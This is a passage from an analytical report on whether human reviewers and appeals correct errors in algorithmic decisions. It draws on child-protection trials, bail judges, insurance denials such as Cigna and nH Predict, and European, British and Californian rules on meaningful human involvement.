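The staff had probably heard things from the caller that didn't fit the score, and they could look up the correct information in the family's records, so a data fault was relatively easy to catch. A flaw in the model itself would be harder to notice. If the model gave too much weight to poverty, for example, a poor family's score would be consistent with everything in the family's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as correct if the model would have produced it without the data fault, so their study can't show whether staff noticed flaws in the model.

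### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether a similar tool helped children. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to go through new reports of abuse and neglect, and send an investigator to about 30 per cent of the families. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. Even the highest score, 20, corresponds to only a 48 per cent chance.

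The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned families to two groups, and teams could see the scores for only one of them. Teams didn't have to look at the scores or act on them, and their decisions had to be unanimous. Their notes show that they consulted the tool in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

Most of the score's predictive power came from a family's past contact with child protection, and the score did not take the new allegation into account. Before the trial, the workers learned from examples why this mattered. State law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history would have a high score, but the team shouldn't send an investigator if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

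Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state to find out how the children fared. Children whose scores were visible had 21 per cent fewer injury-related admissions, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them. All six fell, but none significantly on its own, and simply counting the visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The evidence that the tool protected children is encouraging but not very strong.

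More surprisingly, the workers investigated no more families than before, and they weren't more likely to investigate children with high scores. But they chose better among the cases. Children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of these hospital visits than similar children in the other group, though the difference was only marginally significant. When they investigated, they found an injured child about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without the tool.

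Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation. When teams could see the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that compare a family's present with its past. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Still, the researchers can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, simply reminded people to think about the family's history.

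### Would the algorithm have done as well alone?

The Colorado trial shows that a tool can improve people's decisions. It couldn't directly test whether people improved on the tool, because it had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. State law made such a group impossible by requiring workers to investigate some cases that don't have high scores.

Grimon and Mills therefore simulated it. They ranked the children whose scores had been hidden and supposed that the algorithm would have investigated the riskiest 30 per cent. In many cases, the social workers had made the same choice, so the researchers already knew what happened to the child. For the others, they had to make assumptions:

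- If the workers had investigated a child and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm, because it treats every investigation it would have skipped as useless.
- If the algorithm would have investigated a child and the workers had not, they tried a range of values for how much good an investigation would have done.

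Children did better under the workers with the tool than under the simulated algorithm, unless an investigation did an implausible amount of good, in which case the results were about the same. But the differences were not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the tool "likely outperformed" the algorithm. The favourable assumptions support this conclusion, but the data are also compatible with the workers having added nothing to the algorithm's effect on children's health.

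Another check measured later harm to children whom workers didn't investigate despite a high score. Among those with a score of 20, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when workers didn't have the tool, and about 0.1 above it when they did. Workers with the tool were evidently already finding most of the endangered children in this group, so a rule forcing them to investigate every family with a high score would probably have achieved little more.

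The simulation also suggests that the workers made investigations fairer. If the algorithm had decided alone, more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than under the workers, with no sign that this would have protected them better. The tool may also have corrected the workers. When they could not see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when they could see them. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

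The algorithm was also a weak benchmark. It predicted removal from home, which isn't the same as harm or the benefit of a visit, and it didn't use the allegation that had prompted the call. Nobody designed it to make decisions. Social workers did well to outperform it with only minutes to spend on most families, but their success gives little reason to think that a loan officer would improve on a system built to decide loans.

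### Judges who override and do worse

A reviewer can have plenty of information that an algorithm lacks and still override it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies American bail judges, who see an algorithm's recommendation but don't have to follow it when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

Such decisions are hard to judge because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore compared judges who handled similar groups of defendants but released different shares of them. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. A reviewer who overrides at random has a hit rate equal to their false-override rate, and so adds errors to any system that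 is right more than half the time.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that they did so by making more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and by reacting less strongly to striking events. The rest presumably had similar information in court but gave weight to the wrong parts of it. Removing the power to override would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges.

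### What separates these workplaces?

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) proposes recognising rubber-stamping from a reviewer's working conditions. He calls a system "quasi-automated" if a person formally makes the decision but in practice only approves the machine's. Signs of this include too little time, poor qualifications, missing information and a lack of real authority. He argues for these criteria without testing them. The cases above allow a rough test, although the conditions are better documented in some workplaces than in others.

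| Reviewers | Time per decision | Information beyond the system's inputs | Authority to override | Cost of overriding | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors | 1.2 seconds on average | Patients' files, which former staff say nobody opened | Yes, according to Cigna | Slower work, on a monthly scorecard of cases handled | Doctors, one with over 30 years at Cigna |
| Polish clerks | Too little to consider most cases in detail | An interview with the person | Yes | Fear of trouble with supervisors | Unclear |
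| Spanish police | Unclear | Contact with the woman | Can raise the risk level | More protection to arrange | Unclear |
| Allegheny hotline staff | Unclear | The caller's account | Yes | A supervisor's approval in some cases | Unclear |
| Colorado social workers | Under 15 minutes in about three-quarters of cases | The new allegation | Yes | No penalty for ignoring the tool | Often limited in child protection, with high turnover |
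| Bail judges | Unclear | What they learn in court | Yes | Unclear | Professional judges |

Six workplaces are too few for statistics, and they aren't a fair sample. Journalists and campaigners uncovered the first three because something seemed wrong, while researchers studied the others because good data on outcomes were available. Nobody randomly varied the reviewers' working conditions. Even in Colorado, the researchers varied only whether a team could see the score. The comparison can still rule out some simple explanations.

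**Authority** can't be what separates good review from bad, because reviewers in all six workplaces had at least some formal power to depart from the system. This is a problem for organisations that want to reassure people, since a reviewer's final authority is what seemed to make AI decisions look fairer in the vignette experiments. A Cigna doctor with the power to approve a claim would have that authority even when spending 1.2 seconds on each case.

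Formal authority to overrule an algorithm may also mean little in practice. Wagner describes border police who receive tips from an algorithm about which air passengers to search. They can ignore a tip in theory, but he thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use the search results to test and adjust the system. His evidence comes largely from conversations with people who know the work, so it indicates how officers could lose their discretion in practice but doesn't prove that they have.

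There is a stronger case that **information the system lacks** helps reviewers correct errors. The Colorado teams had the allegation, their discussions shifted towards what the score left out, and the tool helped most in complicated cases. The better bail judges also seem to have relied more on relevant outside information. This makes sense, since a doctor who sees only that two codes don't match can't know whether the patient had a good reason for the test. But the Polish clerks interviewed everyone they profiled and still seldom overrode the system, and most bail judges misused what they knew. Reviewers need relevant information to correct many errors, but also the opportunity and skill to use it.

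The designers of the Colorado tool kept its inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own expertise still mattered. Grimon and Mills suggest that this division of labour may have been essential to the tool's success. The idea is interesting but untested. A tool that also read the allegation might have made better predictions, but it might also have made the workers less careful. We can't tell from the trial which effect would have been larger.

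**Time** matters up to a point. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so review at that speed can't catch an error that only the file would reveal. Wagner cites an estimate that border guards in the European Union have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, which leaves little time to question a computer too. There is much less evidence that extra time helps once reviewers have enough to look at the relevant facts. The tool's benefits in Colorado were concentrated in long discussions, but the teams probably talked longer because the cases were hard. The laboratory evidence on time pressure is also mixed.

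**Making overrides difficult or risky** probably leads reviewers to rubber-stamp, although the field evidence mostly comes from staff and former staff. Polish clerks feared their supervisors, and Cigna's doctors received a scorecard every month. The best causal evidence comes from the laboratory, where people corrected fewer of an AI system's suggestions when correcting them took more effort. But these obstacles don't always lead to rubber-stamping. Allegheny's staff still distinguished wrong scores from right ones when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. A supervisor who asks for a reason may even prevent some bad overrides, which would have helped in the bail courts.

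**Experience** does surprisingly little to explain the differences. The most highly qualified reviewers in the table are the doctors and the judges, but the doctors barely looked at their cases and most of the judges overrode badly. Child protection agencies often have inexperienced staff and high turnover, yet people there seem to have worked well with an algorithm. Experience may still be useful, but a doctor who never opens the file can't apply it, and a judge may not learn much from years of decisions without finding out which ones were mistaken.

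Colorado's social workers also decided in teams, unlike reviewers in the other workplaces. Somebody who has to persuade four colleagues may find it harder to follow a score without thinking, or to override it on a whim. Grimon and Mills found somewhat greater gains in fairness among larger teams, but couldn't detect a difference in how well teams of different sizes protected children. Team size also wasn't random, so teamwork is only a plausible explanation for the trial's success. It would also be expensive to copy for an insurer that already considers one doctor's time too costly.

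An employer usually sets most of these conditions at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Cigna saved money by having its doctors handle claims quickly, without opening files, and counted how many they handled. Changing only one of these conditions might have achieved little. If Cigna had dropped the scorecard but kept the same number of doctors, they would still have had far too many claims to read. Giving them five minutes per claim would not have helped if they still had only the two mismatched codes to look at.

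## Can appeals both give people a say and correct errors?

A Cigna doctor can't tell from two mismatched codes why a patient needed a test, but the patient can explain it. Cigna paid for the vitamin D test only after an appeal.

In routine sign-off, the organisation chooses which cases the reviewer sees, and the reviewer often has only the facts that the system had. In an appeal, the decision subject chooses the case, can supply facts the system lacked, and speaks to someone who can still change the result. An appeal can therefore both give people a say and correct an error. The electrician could send the bank her statements, explain why her income is irregular, and get the loan.

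Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for AI systems as a whole. European data-protection law already contains such a right. Kaminski and Urban classify contestation systems by how precisely the law specifies them and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also substantive rights. A law could, for example, require banks to answer every appeal within 30 days but set no standard for deciding them. Applicants would be heard, but the bank could still refuse them for any reason.

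### Why people want a human to hear the appeal

People generally prefer to have an algorithm's decision reviewed by a human rather than by an algorithm. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that this is because people want to win and expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, participants with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer as a way to influence the decision and ensure understanding.

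This is close to Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation of voice. But a reviewer who is easy to influence may also reverse correct decisions. An applicant who could never repay a loan wants to win as much as the electrician does, and may be just as persuasive.

If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value them more when the system makes more mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers, who each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed in several ways, including whether a human would look again at a rejected application and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

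Offering an appeal raised the chance that job seekers would choose a system by about 16 percentage points. The increase was practically the same at every rate of wrongful rejection, although an appeal could help three times as many qualified applicants at 30 per cent as at 10 per cent. Job seekers cared about mistakes but didn't seem to treat the appeal as a remedy for them. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised the chance that they would choose a system by about 29 points.

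Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt think people may value procedure partly for its own sake. Or applicants may want a second chance whether or not the first decision was a mistake, which would fit Lyons and colleagues' explanation. Either way, the job seekers knew that a re-review was available but not how well it worked, so an employer could probably attract them with an appeal that hardly ever succeeds.

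### What people need in order to contest a decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes for *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. The scenario was Amsterdam's proposed system for finding illegal holiday rentals. Each participant read a fictional letter from their city that accused them of renting illegally, mentioned a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They also saw how much each factor contributed to their risk score, such as 3.87 for the street and 2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

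All of them wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and these numbers didn't help. One interviewee wanted the city to name "the things I have actually missed". A landlord with a permit can answer an accusation by sending a copy, but someone who never rented out the home has to prove that something didn't happen. Some interviewees started to question the system itself only in the second situation. Even then, those who knew little about AI mostly had no use for information about how the system worked.

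Interviewees generally wanted a human reviewer, partly because they thought an AI couldn't change the outcome and a person could deal with unclear cases. They hoped for someone sympathetic who would help find a solution. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city would know so much more than they did.

The interviewees only imagined the accusation, and 13 of the 21 had a background in computing, engineering or law. People without that training would probably find it even harder to challenge a risk score.

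### The same reviewer with different cases

Appeals can make a mediocre reviewer useful if wrong decisions are appealed more often than right ones. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loans, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 10 per cent of wrongly refused applicants would appeal, compared with 1 per cent of those rightly refused. Of the refusals they review, the bank's reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones.

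| | Reviewer checks every refusal | Reviewer hears only appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 10,000 | 190 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 800 | 80 |
| Right refusals reversed | 900 | 9 |
| Mistakes remaining | 1,100 | 929 |

Checking everything adds 100 mistakes, while hearing appeals removes 71. Appeals do better because more than half of them come from people the bank wrongly refused, who make up only a tenth of all refusals. The difference would disappear if rightly and wrongly refused applicants were equally likely to appeal. Wrongly refused applicants are probably more likely to appeal when they know a fact that the system got wrong, as the electrician does. They may be no more likely to appeal when the decision rests on something they can't check, such as a prediction about people who resemble them.

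In practice, the reviewer should also judge appeals better than routine files, because the applicant brings new evidence. But 920 of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants still don't get a loan. Appeals also don't correct wrongly approved loans, since nobody appeals against being given a loan.

### Few appeals, many reversals

American health insurance provides the best figures on how appeals work at scale. Medicare is the public programme for older and disabled people, and private insurers cover more than half of its members through Medicare Advantage plans. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Some insurers use AI to help review requests, but the published figures cover all requests, whether or not AI was involved.

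The health policy research organisation KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, which is roughly 380,000 reversals, or about 9 per cent of all refusals.

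KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. These newest figures differ from the earlier ones, but they don't show that insurers became stricter, because they cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by number of members.

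Appeals are more common when patients need expensive care after a hospital stay. The US health department's inspector general examined requests for such care, including nursing home requests in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). That report covers June 2024 requests to 19 companies that insure 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for professionals in this kind of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) compiles the inspector general's results. The final column below is the share of refusals appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded.

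| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals succeeded at very different rates across the three types of care, but they reversed a fairly similar share of all refusals for each type. Even when patients won, the initial refusal delayed their care by five to six days on average, often while they were still in hospital.

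### What a reversal rate can't show

Patients and doctors appealed against only 18 per cent of insurers' nursing home refusals, and they may have picked the strongest cases, so insurers were not necessarily wrong about 95 per cent of the patients they refused. In the bank example, the reviewer reverses 89 of 190 refusals on appeal, or 47 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

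The reversal rate for Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024 is a poor guide to how often insurers were wrong to refuse, because 88.5 per cent of refusals were never appealed. About 9 per cent of all refusals were overturned on appeal, and about 2 per cent were upheld. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9 per cent to about 98 per cent, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

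Even the lower figure is uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case, the insurer may have decided correctly based on the information it had, even though the patient needed the care.

Insurers may also reverse refusals for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse a refusal than risk this, particularly if they expect few patients to appeal. The inspector general has instead suggested that the threat of independent review makes insurers look more closely at the first appeal. Both explanations would fit the lower reversal rates in two types of insurance without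 automatic outside review (47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace), although those plans also serve different patients.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

People have similarly confused appealed cases with all cases when discussing nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, acquired when it bought naviHealth. The algorithm compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, describes the lawsuit over the algorithm in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

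The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of patients' appeals against such refusals succeeded, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than two in every thousand refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were mistakes. The 90 per cent therefore can't be taken as the algorithm's error rate, although the plaintiffs and some social media users have presented it that way. The 0.2 per cent is far below the inspector general's 18 per cent for nursing homes, but that figure covers refusals to admit patients, whereas Lokken's insurer cut off care that had already begun.

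Routine human review seems to have offered these patients little protection. According to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under that rule, staff could hardly act on what a patient's doctor reported. UnitedHealth has maintained that nH Predict is a guide to planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

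The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. By late September 2026, their case had survived a major challenge and UnitedHealth had been forced to turn over internal information, but the central allegations remained unproven. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a class action on nearly identical facts.

### When reassurance reduces appeals

The share of wrongful refusals corrected on appeal equals the share of wrongly refused people who appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. In the bank example, 10 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal and 80 per cent of them win, so the bank corrects 8 per cent of its wrongful refusals. To correct half of them with the same reviewer, it would need 62.5 per cent of wrongly refused people to appeal.

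Now suppose the bank has a courteous officer phone everyone it refuses, and the calls reassure people so well that only 6 per cent of wrongly refused applicants appeal. The bank then corrects only 4.8 per cent of its wrongful refusals. Even a reviewer who spotted every mistake among the appeals would correct only 6 per cent. If the calls discouraged all refused applicants to the same degree, appeals would fall from 190 to 114, and the bank's managers might think its decisions had improved.

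These numbers are invented, but research on other kinds of decisions suggests that feeling fairly treated does make people less likely to fight a decision. MacCoun describes a survey by Lind and colleagues (2000) of 996 workers who had lost their jobs. The best predictor of whether workers filed a claim for wrongful termination was how they felt their employer had treated them during the dismissal, which mattered more than how much money they expected to win. Interviews four months later indicated that bad treatment was more likely to have led to the claims than the other way round. Lind and colleagues estimated that an employer could save $13,200 per dismissal by making workers feel treated honestly and respectfully.

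Arbitration is a closer parallel to an AI decision with a right of appeal, because a party who dislikes the award can reject it and go to trial. In a study of federal courts in nine US states, people who thought the procedure was fair were more likely to accept the award, and this association (0.47) was stronger than the one between the size of the award and acceptance (0.20).

Doctors' manners may have a similar effect. Primary care doctors who had never faced a malpractice claim spent more time with patients, explained more and did more to draw out their opinions than those who had. Researchers found no such difference among surgeons. Doctors who listen well may also make fewer mistakes, so the finding doesn't prove that listening alone prevents claims.

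All of this evidence is correlational, and none of it shows whether the people who stayed quiet had good cases. Treating workers respectfully when dismissing them would save everyone trouble and leave few mistakes uncorrected if it mainly dissuaded those with hopeless claims. But if it dissuaded workers with strong claims just as often, the employer would save money partly because people it had wronged didn't pursue their claims.

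Researchers haven't yet shown that a reassuring human reviewer reduces appeals against AI decisions, and such a reviewer might even increase them. Hildreth and colleagues found that getting to argue their case raises people's hopes of winning, which may make them more likely to appeal. The officer on the phone could also help the electrician get the loan, and be just as courteous, by telling her how to appeal and which documents to send.

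### People who don't appeal

Social media users often have a right to appeal when a platform removes something they posted. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West that included 230 users who appealed and 245 who didn't. Some of those who didn't appeal didn't know how, and others assumed that the platform would never reply. Some who did appeal reported that the platform had told them they could but hadn't explained how.

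The EU's Digital Services Act deals with part of this problem by requiring all but the smallest online platforms to provide a free, easy-to-use complaints system and forbidding them to decide complaints by automated means alone. But users who expect no answer still have to be persuaded that complaining is worth the effort.

Patients have more at stake than most social media users, but many are too ill to deal with paperwork. A doctor can appeal for them, if the doctor has time. Whether patients appeal also seems to depend on the insurer. KFF found that in 2024 people appealed against only 1.6 per cent of refusals by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, compared with 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser's patients may have had less to complain about or found it harder to complain. Their appeals succeeded 51 per cent of the time, so some of those who didn't appeal might well have won too.

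Unequal access to appeals can make an even-handed system unfair. Suppose half of the bank's 1,000 wrongly refused applicants are used to dealing with officials, and 15 per cent of them appeal. The other half aren't, perhaps because they recently moved to the country, and only 5 per cent of them appeal. If 80 per cent of appeals succeed in both groups, the bank corrects 12 per cent of its mistakes in the first group and 4 per cent in the second. Overall, it still corrects 8 per cent.

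Automatic referral helps people who would otherwise give up halfway, such as Medicare Advantage patients whose insurer rejects their first appeal, but not people who never appeal. Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees thought people accused by an AI system shouldn't be responsible for correcting its mistakes. Some suggested that people in the same position could join together for emotional and practical support, which would also make it easier to spot the system's recurring mistakes.

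An organisation can look for such patterns itself. If the electrician's appeal shows that the system misreads irregular income, the bank can recheck every self-employed applicant it has refused, including those who never appealed.

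## Does the law require correction or only a human presence?

In most of Europe, a person's right to contest a decision made with AI can depend on whether a human took part in it. If the bank's system refused the electrician by itself, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to state her case and challenge the result. If a loan officer actually made the decision with the system's help, the same provision gives her neither right. Her rights under that provision therefore depend on what the officer has to do for the decision to count as human.

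The main rules in Europe, Britain and California all require more than a human presence, but none requires an organisation to show that human review results in fewer wrong decisions than the system would have made alone.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law allows it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

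European data protection regulators warn in joint guidelines, revised in 2018, that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Review has to be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a clerk routinely passes on the system's refusals, the review doesn't meet this test, and the decisions legally count as solely automated.

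The EU's Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

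After SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated even if a human takes the final step. The test is whether the human "draws strongly" on the automated score, but the court didn't say how much reliance that takes. Frequent agreement with the score is as ambiguous a sign of reliance here as it was with the Spanish police and VioGén.

Leaving humans out altogether can lead to a large fine. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and a separate duty to inform people, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Its software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could end a driver's access permanently. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation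 began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review at all, so the case doesn't show how much review would have been enough.

The EU may soon loosen Article 22. The European Commission has proposed replacing the general ban with a rule that permits automated decisions under certain conditions. The Council, which represents national governments, seems less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, found in March that the Council's first draft appeared to drop the Commission's change. However, a later draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) clarified that organisations could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for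 a lender to use the contract exception.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a change.

### Oversight under the AI Act

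Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring correction, because it defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

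These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But the builder only has to make good oversight possible. For example, the Act requires systems that let reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't require evidence that reviewers resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether lawmakers should have stopped at awareness. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some reason for doubt, since a warning about discrimination didn't make the professionals more sceptical.

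The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer spots 60 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent of false matches get past both, but the figure could be as high as 40 per cent if they find the same faces hard to tell apart. Edakoth and colleagues' results suggest that false matches at strict thresholds are hard for people in general to detect, so the second reviewer may add less than lawmakers hoped.

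The duties for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them just before the deadline. The postponed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for these uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) names missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so builders of high-risk systems still lack an agreed technical standard for good oversight.

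### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also relaxed the old ban on such decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell people about it, let them make representations, offer human intervention and let them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive.

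Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says employers need a reviewer who is actively and genuinely involved, has the authority to change the outcome, and can influence it before it takes effect. A reviewer who only hears complaints therefore doesn't turn an automated refusal into a human one, however many refusals they reverse. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November.

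Many employers seem to fall short. The ICO spoke to more than 30 of them about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also describes meaningful human involvement as inconsistently implemented.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in more detail. Its regulations, completed in September 2025, cover technology that makes significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or healthcare without human involvement. To count as involved, a person has to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business has to notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. Businesses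 that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

| Rule | What the reviewer needs | What happens without such a reviewer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and all the relevant data | The ban applies unless an exception does | In force, with changes under discussion |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support, plus a system that allows intervention | The organisation breaches the Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
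| UK Act of 2025 | Active and genuine involvement before the decision takes effect, and authority to change it | People gain rights to information, a say, human intervention and a challenge | In force, with final guidance still to come |
| California's regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | People gain a right to notice and usually to opt out | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

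The four legal tests can identify a reviewer who doesn't examine cases, but not one who examines them and decides badly. A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would presumably fail all four. The American bail judges would probably pass them, even though most of their overrides made things worse.

### The reward for adding a human

The GDPR, the UK Act and California's regulations give organisations a reason to add a reviewer other than to correct errors, because their requirements for automated decisions do not apply to decisions with enough human involvement. The AI Act does not, since a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person oversees it.

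Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a month. Reviewing each refusal for fifteen minutes would take 2,500 hours, while reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 28. The ten-second review doesn't legally qualify, but both reviews produce a file with an employee's name on it. A refused applicant can't tell which review took place, and a regulator can tell only by asking for the records. Until a regulator asks, the bank saves nearly 2,500 hours of staff time a month by doing the shorter review.

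Even a genuine reviewer can leave people with fewer rights. An applicant can insist on being heard if a machine refuses her, but may have no such right under the same law if a conscientious officer does. Human review doesn't make up for losing that right if the officer sees only the information the system used. The electrician needs to explain her irregular income, and she can't do that if the officer never has to speak to her.

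Lawmakers can remove this disadvantage. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets loan applicants request human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, give their view and have the decision reviewed, even if a loan officer took part in the original decision. California encourages appeals by exempting a business from having to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who will consider their evidence and can overturn the decision.

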